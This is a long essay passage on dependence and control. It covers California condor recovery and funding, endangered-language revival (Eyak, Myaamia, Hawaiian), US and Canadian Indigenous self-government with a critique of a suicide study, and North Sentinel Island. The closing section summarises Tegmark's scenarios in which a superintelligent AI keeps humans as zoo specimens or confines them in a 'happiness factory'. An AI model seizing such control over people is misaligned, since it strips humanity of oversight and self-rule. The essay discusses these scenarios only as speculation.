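A count of living condors does not show whether the population sustains itself or depends on zoos to add birds. Redford and colleagues proposed a fuller standard, by which a successfully conserved species should sustain itself, be healthy and genetically robust, and have more than one resilient population in each of the different environments of its historical range. They also classified species by how much management they need, from captive populations to self-sustaining ones. By this standard, the condor has made much progress since 1987 but still does not sustain itself.

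IUCN's Green Status measures how far a species has recovered. A preliminary assessment scored the condor at 25% of full recovery and estimated that it could reach 75% within a century with continued support, according to the Wildlife Conservation Society's *The first 181 IUCN Green Status preliminary assessments* (2021).

The Green Status also measures conservation dependence. Under IUCN guidelines, assessors estimate how far the score would fall over the next ten years if all conservation stopped. A species whose score would drop from 25% to 10%, for example, has a dependence of 15 percentage points.

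Ten years is a short time for a bird that can live for 60. If California's condors declined by 12% a year, the worst rate in the 2012 model, about 28% would remain after a decade (0.88¹⁰). The species would still be present, so its score might barely change even though it was heading for extinction. The measure therefore works better for species that decline quickly, while projections over several decades are more informative for the condor.

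### When a custodian's money or interest fails

The Peregrine Fund, a non-profit, manages the Arizona and Utah flock and runs the largest condor breeding programme. It has spent $30 million on condors over 30 years, 30% of it from federal partners, and expects recovery to cost another $100 million over the next three decades. The Peregrine Fund (2026) budgeted $3.27 million for condors in 2026 but expected only $1.825 million in income. Federal support for its core field operations was due to fall significantly that year, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026).

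The organisation has promised to continue, and a shortfall at one institution need not doom the species, because zoos, government agencies, the Yurok Tribe in northern California and other non-profits also look after condors. But a funding gap could do damage that is slow to repair even after the money returns. Replacing one free-flying adult takes two or three captive-bred juveniles, because young birds are more likely to die and take years to start breeding.

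Timing matters in other conservation work too. After the US government cancelled grants for growing native plant seed, the Institute for Applied Ecology ended contracts with a dozen farmers in New Mexico, Arizona and Colorado, according to High Country News. The farmers had already prepared their fields, and some of the plants were on a truck to them.

A custodian may also have the money but put other priorities first. By June 2026 the US Senate was considering a bill to limit the federal government's power to ban lead ammunition on some federal land. If it passed, condor programmes could have more poisoned birds to treat even if their budgets were not cut.

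Long-term agreements can reduce these risks. In *Conservation-Reliant Species*, Goble, Wiens and colleagues (2012) consider how a species could come off the endangered list if someone had committed to managing it afterwards. But they question whether society will pay to do this for so many species. The agreements also depend on people continuing to fund and enforce them.

### Degrees of management

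Someone might reply that the condor's situation is not unusual, because nearly all wild species now live under some human management. Governments set hunting limits, maintain parks and decide which forests to clear. Even animals that nobody feeds or tags may survive only because a law protects their habitat.

The condor is a good reason not to treat every dependent species as a failure. A free-flying condor that needs a yearly blood test still chooses where to fly and which condors to join, so it has far more freedom than one in an aviary. It would make little sense to withhold treatment so that the survivors could count as truly wild.

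But species differ greatly in how much help they need and how soon they would suffer without it. A deer population may need only a hunting limit, while about one in five California condors needed treatment for lead poisoning each year in the 2012 study. The condor's managers are also mostly protecting it from other people. If everyone stopped shooting animals with lead ammunition, condors would need much less care, whereas black-footed ferrets would still face plague.

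## Recorded languages and spoken languages: Eyak, Myaamia and Hawaiian

In 1992, the year conservationists began releasing captive-bred condors, the linguist Michael Krauss asked whether people should mourn the loss of a language any less than the loss of the California condor. His example was Eyak, an Alaskan language that then had two elderly speakers. His essay appeared in *Endangered Languages* (Hale, Krauss and colleagues, 1992), a collection that urged linguists to act before most of the world's languages disappeared. Krauss noted that a language, unlike a species, can sometimes come back after it has lost all its native speakers, as Hebrew did.

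The last native speaker of Eyak died in 2008, but the linguist Michael Krauss had already recorded the language in depth. The Miami people of Indiana and Oklahoma lost their last speakers of Myaamia by the early 1960s and later relearned it from old documents. Hawaiian has always had native speakers, and since the 1980s more children have learned to speak it in immersion preschools, where teachers use only Hawaiian.

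### Whether children learn it

Krauss graded languages by whether children learn them. He called a language moribund if no children were learning it as their mother tongue, and endangered if children were still learning it but would stop within the coming century under present conditions. He called all other languages safe.

A language can have plenty of adult speakers and still be in trouble, so a count of speakers can mislead. In 1982 interviewers visited 59 homes of pupils at a school on the Hualapai reservation in Arizona. They found that 92% of the pupils came from homes where Hualapai was the main language, yet the children spoke mostly English, even at home.

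Krauss estimated that 149 of the 187 Native languages still spoken in the United States and Canada were moribund. He had much less evidence for the world as a whole. He assumed there were 6,000 languages, classed about 600 as safe, mainly because they had at least 100,000 speakers, and warned that the coming century would see "the death or the doom" of the other 90%. That is closer to a worst case than a forecast, because half of all languages had fewer than about 6,000 speakers, and a small language can last for centuries if children keep learning it.

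Bromham, Dinnage and colleagues (2021), in *Global predictors of language endangerment and the future of linguistic diversity*, used a statistical model to test 51 possible predictors of endangerment, including population, legal recognition, education policy and features of the environment, across 6,511 spoken languages. Languages tended to be more endangered where there were more roads, which may encourage people to move, and where people spent more years in school.

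*What is the future of the world's linguistic diversity?* forecasts language loss by combining demographic information about speakers with the rate at which road networks are growing in each area. If only grandparents speak a language, for example, it will lose its last speakers within a few decades unless someone younger learns it. Its model predicts that, without intervention, the rate of loss could triple within 40 years to at least one language a month, and that 1,500 languages could no longer be spoken by 2100.

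The monthly figure fits other evidence. Leonard (2023), in *Refusing "Endangered Languages" Narratives*, cites the Catalogue of Endangered Languages' finding that a language goes out of use about every 12 weeks. That is about four a year, and triple that rate would be roughly one a month. Losing 1,500 by 2100 would take an average of 19 a year, so losses would have to accelerate beyond one a month. That total would still be half of the 3,000 that Krauss expected to become extinct.

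The links with roads and schools are correlations, and a school that teaches in the local language may well protect it. Bromham and colleagues recommend bilingual education.

*Language endangerment*, a review of what linguists can borrow from conservation biology, lists the IUCN criteria and population viability analysis among the tools that may be much less useful for languages. One likely reason is that a whole generation can grow up healthy and numerous without its parents' language, which has no parallel in a species such as the condor.

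### Eyak on tape

Krauss defined documentation as a grammar, a dictionary and a collection of texts, to which linguists could now add audio and video. The grammar explains how speakers build words and sentences, and the texts show them doing it. Krauss also wanted a network of archives to keep this material safe and let people use it.

According to Krauss's history of the research, travellers wrote lists of Eyak words from 1778 onwards, and someone made a phonograph recording in 1899. Krauss's own work was far more thorough. He made recordings between 1963 and 1975 and in 1970 compiled a dictionary that University of Alaska Fairbanks' *Overview of the Eyak Language* calls "massive". He later worked on a grammar of 500–1,000 pages, according to the university's *M. Krauss*.

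Marie Smith Jones, the last native speaker of Eyak, died in 2008. Her descendants did not become fluent because of the stigma in Alaska's Native villages against speaking anything but English, according to a news report reposted on the blog Goddesschess (2010).

By 2010 the only person speaking Eyak was Guillaume Leduey, a young Frenchman who had become interested in it at 12. He searched for tapes and texts and found a book of tales that Krauss had transcribed from the storyteller Anna Nelson Harry. At first he could follow the words on the page as he listened but did not understand them, according to The Cordova Times' *Eyak language and culture are growing globally* (2018). He went to Alaska in 2010 to study with Krauss, who helped him with pronunciation and grammar. Like the young honeyeaters that learned little from loudspeakers, he benefited from a live teacher.

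According to the online article *Eyak language*, Leduey is now regarded as fluent, but Eyak still counts as dormant because it has no native speakers. He teaches the language, and an annual camp in Cordova, Alaska, offers lessons to Eyak descendants and anyone else who wants to learn. Three descendants of the last speakers, including Jones's daughter, help lead the project, according to Cultural Survival. The project's website has a growing dictionary with audio clips, and community members can request Eyak translations of words they need.

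Even this unusually full record contains very little spontaneous conversation, because most of the texts are stories. A learner can study how Harry told a tale, but has much less evidence of how Eyak speakers teased each other, argued or calmed a baby. These are some of the first things a family would need to raise a child in the language.

Other records have similar gaps. Seifart et al. (2018) urge linguists to pay more attention to the social settings in which people speak. They also warn of a "transcription bottleneck", in which researchers can record far more speech than they have time to write out. A community may therefore own hours of recordings that learners cannot yet use.

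### Myaamia from paper

The Miami had no fluent speakers left to record when they began to revive Myaamia. The US government had split the community in 1846 by forcing many families from Indiana to Kansas, and it later moved some of them to what is now Oklahoma. Many children went to boarding schools that forbade them to speak their language. When Daryl Baldwin, a member of the tribe, looked for speakers in the early 1990s, he learned that the last had died about the time he was born, according to NEH's *Family, Tribe, and Revitalization Myaamia Language*. He had found typed lists of Myaamia words among his grandfather's possessions.

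Those lists were a tiny part of a written record that spans about 300 years. Staff at the Myaamia Center, at Miami University in Ohio, collect digital copies of the documents and transcribe the old handwriting exactly. Many of the writers were French, so someone has to translate their explanations into English before linguists can study the Myaamia words (Myaamia Center, *How We Revitalize the Myaamia Language*, 2025). The linguist David Costa has worked with Baldwin on the language's pronunciation and retranslated its old stories.

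A missing word may be reconstructed from a related language. Jessie Little Doe Baird is reviving Wampanoag, which people in south-eastern New England stopped speaking in the nineteenth century. She could not find its word for "dog", so she took *olomus* from Maliseet-Passamaquoddy, a living relative, and adjusted its sounds to match the regular differences between the two languages. The result, *anum*, is an inference, but it is much better than an invented word. Perley (2025), in *Documenting the Unexpected*, gives her reconstruction as an example of the new uses people are finding for colonial documents.

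Learners also need words for things that no missionary saw. At Miami youth camps, staff staying at a Super 8 motel called it *palaanikaani*, "eight building". A young Miami man named the chess pieces after Miami roles, so the king became *akima*, "chief". Leonard (2011), in *Challenging "Extinction" through Modern Miami Language Practices*, records a 12-year-old explaining that "the object of the game is *pakamaci akima*", "you strike the chief". An earlier speaker would probably have used a form meaning "he or she strikes the chief", but the boy carried over the English use of "you" to mean anyone.

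Wesley Leonard, a linguist and member of the tribe, sees nothing wrong with this. He asks why linguists call it "attrition" when an Indigenous language changes but "change" when English does. He is right that borrowing from a neighbouring language is normal and does not make a language less real. But he also reports that most Miamis had only limited proficiency and that players usually explained complicated rules in English. English speakers who borrow French words can still explain such rules in their own language.

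Few families were passing Myaamia on to their children when Leonard wrote in 2011, so by Krauss's test the revival was at an early stage. Leonard objects to judging it mainly by such tests. One blogger gave it a 1% chance of success without asking what the Miami wanted. They wanted a stronger Miami identity and knowledge of their culture, along with some ability to speak the language. According to Miami University, the Center's assessment brief also treats the language as a source of identity first and a means of communication second. A programme can meet those aims without producing many fluent speakers, though a parent who wants to raise a child in Myaamia will still need to become fluent.

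The Miami Tribe directs the Center and shares its cost with the university under a 2008 agreement, according to Harvard Kennedy School. The Center had one employee in 2001 and now has 26. By the end of the 2026 academic year, 145 students had graduated through the university's programme for tribe members, according to Miami University (2026). These figures show that the work has lasted and grown, but they don't measure how well anyone speaks the language.

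The Center houses an institute that trains other communities to revive their languages from archives, and its apprentices come from ten Indigenous communities in California, Oregon, Wisconsin and Oklahoma, according to WYSO (2025).

### Hawaiian in the classroom

Hawaiian had advantages that Eyak and Myaamia lacked. It had a large written literature, including more than a century of newspapers, and some elders had spoken it all their lives. But by the early 1980s few children were growing up speaking it outside the small island of Niʻihau.

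A group of Hawaiian educators learned that Māori in New Zealand were running preschools entirely in their own language, and copied the idea. They opened the first Pūnana Leo, or "language nest", on Kauaʻi in 1984. Two years later, parents who did not want their children to switch to English at school lobbied the state legislature for immersion classes in public schools, according to the Hawaiʻi State Department of Education. The state began with two programmes in 1987.

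There are now 33 immersion schools with just over 2,600 students, 67% more than a decade ago, according to Hawaiʻi Public Radio's *Hawaiian immersion education leaders need more funding, staff to grow the program* (2025). The number of preschools has grown to 12. A teacher quoted in The Maui News' *Report shows use of Hawaiian language growing at home* (2025) says that some former students now send their own children to immersion classes and that more students speak Hawaiian at home.

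Immersion schools give children thousands of hours of ordinary talk, which neither an archive nor a summer camp can provide. Children hear Hawaiian while a teacher settles a quarrel or explains long division, and they have to answer in it. But most still depend on a school to teach them the language that they would once have learned from their families. Hawaiian will be much more secure if most former students speak it at home as adults.

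The main obstacle is a shortage of teachers. The ideal number of Hawaiian-medium teachers rose from about 59 to 100 over the past decade, according to Ka Wai Ola's *From Speaker to Teacher*, and these teachers have to come from a limited pool of highly fluent speakers. Two University of Hawaiʻi campuses produced only 12 licensed immersion teachers in 2025. Many other employers also want fluent speakers, according to Civil Beat's *Hawaiian Language Schools Grow As DOE Shrinks. There's One Big Problem* (2026).

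Hawaiian speakers also share control with the state. An independent organisation, ʻAha Pūnana Leo, runs the preschools, but the education department runs most of the schools that follow. In 2025 the department proposed renting less space to one preschool to make room for older immersion students, but it let the preschool keep its two classrooms after families protested, according to Civil Beat's *Students Are Missing Out On The Right To Hawaiian Immersion, Lawsuits Say* (2025).

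Families have some legal power over the state because Hawaiʻi's Supreme Court has ruled that the department has a constitutional duty to provide access to immersion education. Two lawsuits filed in August 2025 accuse the department of failing to do so, partly because of waiting lists. In June 2026 the department told its board that it was working to meet increasing demand (Oyadomari-Chun, 2026, *Progress Report on Kaiapuni Strategic Implementation Plan*). It is adding a programme at another school on Hawaiʻi Island.

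### The 1992 dispute

Krauss wanted linguists to record moribund languages quickly and to help communities keep the others alive through teaching materials, television and lobbying. Otherwise, he warned, linguistics might become the only science to ignore the disappearance of 90% of its subject. Ken Hale, who organised the collection, argued that although languages had always died, powerful states were now overwhelming small cultures on a new scale, and the world was losing ways of thinking as well as words.

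The phonetician Peter Ladefoged praised their work but disagreed with their assumptions. In *Another view of endangered languages* (1992), he wrote that their views would be inappropriate in some African countries where he had worked. Tanzania, for example, was striving for unity, and many people there saw the spread of Swahili as a major part of that effort. He also argued that speakers may choose to give up a language, and that a linguist should not assume they are wrong to do so.

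His argument is persuasive against a linguist who wants a village to stay as it is for the sake of science. A mother may reasonably care more about her son's schooling than about a rare verb form. But the Tanzanian example concerns what a government wants, which may differ from what the speakers of a small language want. Leonard adds that people in most of the world speak several languages, so they can learn Swahili or English to get a job without abandoning another language.

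A decision to change languages does not always reveal what parents would prefer, either. The anthropologist Bernard Perley grew up in New Brunswick, Canada, speaking only Maliseet. On his first day of school, he could not understand anyone or make himself understood. His mother began speaking English at home to help him, and by the end of high school it was his stronger language. Her choice was sensible, but she would have had a better option if the school had taught in both languages.

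Other people had no choice. Leonard quotes an elder from the Warm Springs reservation in Oregon who remembered that her boarding school punished children for speaking their language until they believed it was bad. He also cites a Miami elder who thought boarding school had done the children good, and suggests that the school had taught her to think so. That may be true, but outsiders should be careful with this explanation, because they could use it to dismiss anyone who is content to speak English.

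Recording a language with its speakers' consent avoids much of the conflict. Parents remain free to raise their children in Swahili or English, and their grandchildren can still decide to learn the older language from the recordings. A rescue programme needs a stronger justification if it presses families to keep using a language they want to give up.

Kruijt and Turin (2017) observe that linguists have published much more about endangered languages since then. But according to Seifart and his co-authors, only a few institutions have reorganised their work around documentation as Krauss asked them to.

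### Zombie voices and sleeping languages

Perley thinks that recording can become a poor substitute for keeping a language in use. In his 2012 article "Zombie Linguistics", he criticised experts who rush to record a last speaker and then describe the language as saved. He called such recordings "zombie voices", neither dead nor alive. He also argued that words such as "death" and "extinction" influence what people try to do about a language.

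Recording a language can compete with teaching it for a school's time and money. At a workshop on a reservation, a language teacher told Perley that a linguist wanted staff to record every time people used their endangered language. If the staff spent their time and money recording the elders, they would have none left to teach the children. The same teacher had seen boys at break playing a fast Japanese card game and using the language's numbers more quickly than he could. That was a better sign for the language than another recording of an elder counting.

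Perley uses old records himself. He and his mother, a fluent speaker, have searched a nineteenth-century Maliseet dictionary for forgotten words, and he has turned a story that folklorists had rewritten for outsiders into a bilingual graphic novel. He objects when records end up serving researchers more than the people whose language they contain.

The linguist Joshua Nash accepted many of Perley's concerns, but thought he might be generalising from Maliseet to cases that differ from it (Nash, 2013, *Response and Rejoinder to Perley's 'Zombie Linguistics'*). The objection is fair. Maliseet still had fluent speakers who could teach, so spending money on recording could mean less money for lessons. When a language has one frail speaker and no learners, a recording may be all that a later generation can use. Ruth Singer, inviting other linguists to discuss Perley's article, asked whether they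 had to choose between the two approaches (Singer, 2012, *Linguistics in the Pub Tuesday 17th July*). Myaamia is good evidence that they don't, since its revival would have been impossible without documents written by outsiders.

Leonard's main objection is to the word "extinct", which linguists applied to Myaamia after its last speakers died. A girl at a Miami camp asked how she could be speaking the language if it was dead. An extinct species is normally gone for good, so a funder who hears that a language is extinct may see no point in paying for lessons. Leonard argues that a language is something people do, and that they can start again if they have records and the means to learn from them. Miamis therefore say Myaamia was sleeping.

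Many linguists now use similar terms. Pérez Báez and Spence adopt Leonard's metaphor and write of "language awakening", and Bromham uses "sleeping" for any language that nobody speaks any more. Others still call Myaamia extinct, according to Anthropology News. Krauss had partly anticipated Leonard when he wrote that a language with a limited role in schools or ceremonies could return to everyday use if people wanted it enough. But he also called moribund languages "doomed" unless something dramatic changed, and later writers repeated the prediction more often than the exception.

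"Sleeping" is a better word than "extinct" for Myaamia and Eyak, because both have good records and people who want to use them. It is too hopeful for a language that nobody wrote down or recorded. Its speakers' descendants have nothing to learn from, so "extinct" is accurate. Many of the languages that may fall out of use this century still have fluent speakers, as ANU's *1,500 endangered languages at high risk* points out, so their communities can still make recordings and, with enough support, teach their children.

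## Indigenous peoples under a stronger state

Hawaiian-speaking families can sue the state for places in immersion classes, but the state still runs most of the schools. Many Indigenous peoples have similarly survived as peoples, while a more powerful government decides how much control they have over their own land, schools and police. The terms of this arrangement are unusually clear in American law.

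### Wards of the United States

By the late 1820s the Cherokee had a written constitution, courts and a newspaper printed partly in Cherokee. They lived on land that treaties with the United States recognised as theirs. Georgia wanted the land and passed laws to abolish Cherokee government there, so the Cherokee asked the US Supreme Court to intervene.

In *Cherokee Nation v. Georgia* (1831), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that it could not hear the case because the Cherokee were not a foreign state. Chief Justice John Marshall called tribes "domestic dependent nations" and compared their relation to the United States to that of "a ward to his guardian". A year later, the court ruled in a different case that Georgia's laws had no force on Cherokee land. Federal soldiers drove most of the Cherokee west in 1838 anyway, and thousands died.

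Marshall's descriptions of tribes as nations and as wards conflict, since only a nation governs itself. Tribes have relied on their status as nations ever since, but for more than a century the government mostly treated them as wards. In 1903 the Supreme Court held that Congress could break a treaty with a tribe without the tribe's consent.

Many reservations are land that tribes kept when they gave up the rest by treaty. The federal government holds much of this land in trust, which limits a tribe's power to sell or mortgage it. In 1887 Congress began dividing reservations into family plots and opening the remaining land to settlers. Tribal land shrank from about 138 million acres to 48 million by 1934.

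The government also took charge of schooling. In 2024 the US Interior Department reported that it had identified 417 federal Indian boarding schools and confirmed that at least 973 children had died at them.

In 1953 Congress adopted a policy of ending its relationship with tribes. The Menominee of Wisconsin, who owned a forest and a sawmill, lost their recognition as a tribe in 1961. They then had to pay state taxes, and they closed their hospital and sold some of their land. Congress restored their status in 1973.

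The Indian Self-Determination and Education Assistance Act of 1975 began the present policy. It lets a tribe take over federal programmes, such as a school, a clinic or a police force, along with the money the government would have spent on them. The tribe can then hire the teachers and set priorities. But Congress still decides the budget and could repeal the act.

### Self-rule and income

Stephen Cornell and Joseph Kalt, who helped found a Harvard research project on tribal economies in the 1980s, studied why some reservations prospered under the new policy while others stayed poor. They reported finding no tribe with lasting economic success in which outsiders made the major decisions. Forestry provided a fairly direct comparison. A tribe, unlike a federal official, loses money if its logs sell badly, and tribes that relied more on their own foresters and less on federal ones had more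 productive timber operations and got better prices.

Cornell and Kalt think tribes need more than self-rule. Tribes also did better when their courts were independent of elected politicians and when their form of government matched their members' ideas of legitimate authority.

A tribe with capable leaders may both take over more programmes and run better businesses, so these comparisons cannot show how much self-rule contributes. Some evidence even suggests that self-rule can hold incomes back. A 1953 law gave state courts power over many cases on certain reservations without requiring the tribes' consent. The economists Terry Anderson and Dominic Parker found in 2008 that incomes on those reservations had grown faster than on others, perhaps because outside lenders trusted state courts more. A tribe might still reasonably give up some income to keep its own courts.

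### Youth suicide in British Columbia

The best-known evidence on self-government and wellbeing comes from Canada's First Nations, the Indigenous peoples there who are neither Inuit nor Métis. *Cultural Continuity as a Hedge Against Suicide in Canada's First Nations*, a 1998 paper by the psychologists Chandler and Lalonde, compared youth suicide across the 196 First Nations communities, or bands, of British Columbia.

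Chandler and Lalonde began with the theory that people protect their future selves because they see those selves as their own. In earlier interviews, 84% of about 50 actively suicidal adolescents could not explain how they remained the same person over time, while psychiatric patients of the same age who were not suicidal could. Chandler and Lalonde reasoned that a culture also connects young people to a past and a future, so disrupting it would put them at greater risk of suicide.

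They had no direct measure of cultural continuity, so they used government data to find six signs that a band was rebuilding its culture or regaining control of its affairs:

- It had begun pursuing title to its traditional land before the province-wide negotiations started.
- It had won a large measure of legal self-government.
- Most of its pupils attended a school run by the band.
- It had some control over health care, such as funding for permanent staff in the community.
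- It had at least one building set aside for cultural use.
- It had substantial control of police and fire services, judged largely by whether it owned firefighting equipment.

Coroners recorded 97 suicides among First Nations people aged 15 to 24 between 1987 and 1992. That was 108.4 per 100,000 a year, compared with 24.0 for all young people in the province. The rate was lower wherever a marker was present:

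| Marker | Share of First Nations youth living with it | Suicide rate with it | Suicide rate without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-government | 12.3% | 18.2 | 121.0 |
| Land claims | 64.3% | 86.8 | 147.3 |
| Education | 21.8% | 71.1 | 116.2 |
| Health services | 46.4% | 89.0 | 125.1 |
| Cultural facilities | 61.7% | 99.4 | 128.7 |
| Police and fire services | 62.1% | 99.0 | 123.7 |

Bands with none of the markers had a youth suicide rate of 137.5, and bands with all six had no youth suicides. A statistical test for a trend between these extremes gave a result that would arise by chance less than once in 500 times.

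In *Cultural Continuity as a Moderator of Suicide Risk among Canada's First Nations*, Chandler and Lalonde repeated their British Columbia study with data for 1993 to 2000. They also counted adult suicides and added two markers: a band council with a majority of women, and local control of child and family services. Each marker was again associated with a lower suicide rate, and communities with all eight had no suicides. This shows that the pattern lasted, but not that it holds elsewhere, because they studied the same bands with mostly the same markers.

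In a 2007 study, Lalonde and his colleagues examined 150 First Nations communities in the province, according to The Tyee's *Reclaim Indigenous Language* (2016). Where more than half of a community's members knew an Indigenous language, the youth suicide rate was about a sixth of the rate elsewhere, as Oster, Grier and colleagues (2014) report in *Cultural continuity, traditional Indigenous language, and diabetes in Alberta First Nations*. In Queensland, Australia, by contrast, young Indigenous people were about as likely to die by suicide in areas with more speakers of Indigenous languages as in areas with fewer. The two results are hard to compare, though, because few people in most of the Queensland areas spoke an Indigenous language.

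*Examining community-level protection from Alaska Native suicide* (Rasmus, Wexler and colleagues, 2024) credits this work with broadening suicide research to include community, culture and history. It remains much less certain that community control kept suicide rates down.

### Whether control lowers the suicide rate

The number of bands without a youth suicide is almost no evidence of what protected them. Chandler and Lalonde put great weight on this number, which was 111, more than half of the total. But the bands were small. If 97 deaths had fallen at random among 196 bands of equal size, about (195/196)⁹⁷, or 61%, of the bands would have had none. The actual share was 57%.

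The later chapter also states that more than 90% of the suicides in the first study occurred in fewer than 10% of the bands, which is impossible given the original counts. If 111 bands had no suicides, the other 85 had at least one each, so the 19 worst-affected bands had at most 31 of the 97 deaths.

The gap between self-governing bands and the rest is harder to attribute to chance. About 2,200 young people lived in self-governing communities, and two of them died by suicide. At the rate found elsewhere, about 13 would have died. The rate of 18.2 is imprecise because it rests on only two deaths, but even seven deaths would have made it only about half the rate in other bands. However, suicides can cluster because one death may put the victim's friends and relatives at greater risk, so chance plays a larger role than a simple calculation allows for.

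Even if the difference is real, self-government may not have caused it. Winning self-government takes stable leadership and years of effort, and a community capable of both may have fewer suicides anyway. Suicides could also hinder self-government, since a community dealing with repeated deaths may have little energy for negotiations. Chandler and Lalonde acknowledge that some third factor might explain both self-government and lower suicide rates.

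They did test one obvious explanation, poverty. In the later data, a combined measure of income, employment, education and housing correlated only weakly with a band's suicide rate (0.11, not statistically significant). Self-government was harder to separate from the other markers, because all but two of the self-governing bands had at least five of the others.

Official figures suggest a larger role for economic conditions. Kumar and Tjepkema's Statistics Canada report, *Suicide among First Nations people, Métis and Inuit (2011-2016)*, found that First Nations adults aged 25 or over had twice the suicide risk of non-Indigenous adults of the same age and sex. Differences in income, work, education and marital status accounted for 66% of the excess, and adding whether people lived on a reserve raised this to 78%. This finding and the earlier one can both be right. If nearly all bands are poor,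 poverty will not explain much of the difference between them, but it can explain much of the difference between First Nations people and other Canadians. Self-government might also save lives partly by bringing jobs, in which case adjusting for employment would hide some of its benefit.

The "culture" in the researchers' title also doesn't quite fit what they measured. Oster and colleagues point out that the markers, which include owning a fire engine, may reflect administrative autonomy as well as cultural continuity. Oster's team, which included members of the Piikani Blackfoot and Ermineskin Cree nations, interviewed ten Cree and Blackfoot leaders in Alberta about both ideas. The leaders described self-determination as "being a self-sufficient Nation" and linked its loss to poor health, but many thought it would mean little without their language and traditions. Across 31 First Nations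 in the province, diabetes was less common where more people knew their language, even after the team adjusted for economic conditions.

Greenland is a useful test because a whole country gained autonomy at once. Denmark granted it home rule in 1979 and wider powers in 2009. *Time trends and geographical patterns in suicide among Greenland Inuit* (Seidler, Tolstrup and colleagues, 2023) reports that the annual suicide rate among Greenland Inuit rose from 28.7 per 100,000 in the early 1970s to 120.5 in the late 1980s, then fell to 81.3 by 2015–2018. The rate had been no higher than 3.5 between 1901 and 1960, and Greenland was a Danish colony for most of that period.

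Colonial rule alone had not produced a high suicide rate in Greenland, and home rule did not prevent the worst years. Seidler and colleagues connect the rise to the rapid modernisation that began in the 1950s, and to the drinking and childhood abuse that followed. A new parliament could not undo the harm already done to children born in the 1960s. Conditions also vary widely under the same government. The suicide rate in the capital has fallen by more than half since the 1980s, while remote East Greenland, which has fewer jobs and services, recently had three times the national rate.

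The evidence makes it plausible that control over local institutions prevents some suicides, but it does not show how many. A study that followed communities before and after they took over their schools or clinics would be more informative. The existing results count against a common argument for wardship, that a people will come to harm without supervision, because the communities in British Columbia with the most control had some of the lowest suicide rates.

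### North Sentinel Island

In *Custer Died for Your Sins* (1969), the Standing Rock Sioux writer Vine Deloria Jr. called for a "cultural leave-us-alone agreement". The people of North Sentinel Island, in the Bay of Bengal, have something close to one, although they never negotiated it. India claims the island but does not govern life there. It bans outsiders from approaching and patrols the surrounding waters.

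Nobody knows how many Sentinelese there are, but estimates often fall between 50 and 200. In 1880 a British officer seized six of them and took them to Port Blair, where the two adults soon died. He sent the four children home with presents. Indian officials and anthropologists later left coconuts and other gifts on the beach, and in 1991 some islanders came out and accepted gifts by hand. The government ended these visits later that decade, partly because contact had brought disease to other Andaman peoples.

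The Sentinelese have usually shot arrows to keep outsiders away. They killed two fishermen in 2006 and an American missionary in 2018. In 2025 Indian police arrested another American who had landed briefly and left a coconut and a can of cola. A single visitor could bring influenza or measles to people who may have no immunity to either.

Most other uncontacted peoples live in the Amazon, where loggers and miners are a greater danger than missionaries. Survival International, which campaigns for Indigenous peoples, counted 196 uncontacted groups in ten countries in 2025 and warned that half could disappear within ten years unless governments and companies acted. This forecast is a campaigner's judgement about people nobody can count properly, but the danger is real. By the 1990s, settlers had killed most of a small people in Brazil's Tanaru area. Officials then protected the forest around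 the only survivor, who lived there alone until he died in 2022.

Protection can also succeed. Brazilian officials monitor the uncontacted Massaco people from a distance, by examining abandoned camps and using automatic cameras, and believe the population has grown considerably since the early 1990s.

### Freedom at another's pleasure

The Sentinelese govern themselves more completely than any American tribe. They make their own rules, teach their own children and take no money from the state. Yet they have no vote in India and no practical way to go to court, and a future government could lift the ban on visiting their island. India has already approved a port, an airport and a new town on Great Nicobar, which is in the same territory and is home to the largely uncontacted Shompen.

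In *Republicanism* (1997), the philosopher Philip Pettit calls this kind of vulnerability domination. He argues that you are free only if nobody else has the power to interfere in your choices as they please. An enslaved man with a kind master may do what he likes all day, but he is still unfree because the master could stop him at any moment. By this standard, an Indigenous people is also unfree if a stronger state leaves it alone but could interfere whenever it chose.

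The idea fits American tribes better than the Sentinelese. People who know they are dominated may flatter those with power over them and avoid asking for too much, as a tribal official might when Congress is setting next year's budget. The Sentinelese probably know nothing of the law that protects them, so it cannot make them cautious or deferential, though they still bear the risk that the law will change.

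*Beyond geopolitics* (2026), an editorial on Greenland's suicide crisis, argues that President Trump's talk of acquiring the country threatens its people's sense of control over their lives. Trump has talked of buying Greenland even though it has its own parliament.

Some people will think how a people is treated matters much more than all this. A sick child needs a good clinic, whoever runs it, and Greenland shows that autonomy does not guarantee good lives. Self-government can also protect unfair treatment within a group. In *Santa Clara Pueblo v. Martinez* (1978), the US Supreme Court would not overturn a tribe's rule that denied membership to the children of women, but not of men, who married outsiders. The philosophers Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer have argued against Pettit that an unused power reduces freedom only to the extent that someone is likely to use it. On their view, the people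 of North Sentinel lose very little freedom if India will almost certainly keep guarding the island.

This objection is right that power and treatment are separate questions, and that a people can gain one without the other. But it assumes that someone can predict how the stronger party will behave. The Menominee tribe lost its federal recognition under one act of Congress in 1961 and regained it under another in 1973. Many supporters of dividing up the reservations and of the boarding schools sincerely believed they were helping. When the stronger party alone decides what counts as good treatment, the weaker one has little protection against its mistakes.

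If law or politics gives a weaker people some control over a stronger one, it can be less dominated even without equal strength. Canada's constitution has recognised Aboriginal and treaty rights since 1982, so Parliament, unlike the US Congress, cannot abolish such rights with an ordinary law. But in *Red Skin, White Masks* (2014), the Yellowknives Dene political theorist Glen Coulthard argues that a state that grants recognition on its own terms leaves its power over Indigenous land largely intact.

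The Sentinelese cannot negotiate terms with India without risking infection. For now, the most India can do is respect their refusal of contact and make its protection of them harder for a later government to withdraw.

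## Humans kept alive by a superintelligence

The Sentinelese survive because a far stronger state has chosen to leave them alone. Some writers on AI think all of humanity could come to depend on a superintelligence in a similar way. It might leave people on Earth, move them into shelters, run them as software, or store only records of them.

### The zookeeper and other futures

The physicist Max Tegmark's *Life 3.0* (2017) describes 12 possible futures with advanced AI. In the "zookeeper" future, an all-powerful AI keeps some humans as an entertaining curiosity, much as people keep pandas in zoos and vintage computers in museums. It might keep only a minimal breeding population. By the standards geneticists use for captive animals, that could be 2,000 to 4,000 people, at most about one in two million of those now alive.

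Tegmark expects people in an AI's zoo to have less fulfilling lives than they could, because humans design zoos more for visitors than for pandas. The AI would provide food, health and safety, and just enough stimulation to make people interesting to watch. In a second version of the scenario, designers told a friendly AI to keep at least a billion humans safe and happy. It confines them to a "happiness factory", where it entertains them with virtual reality and drugs, and uses the rest of Earth for other things. A welfare inspector might find little wrong, since everyone would be healthy and content.

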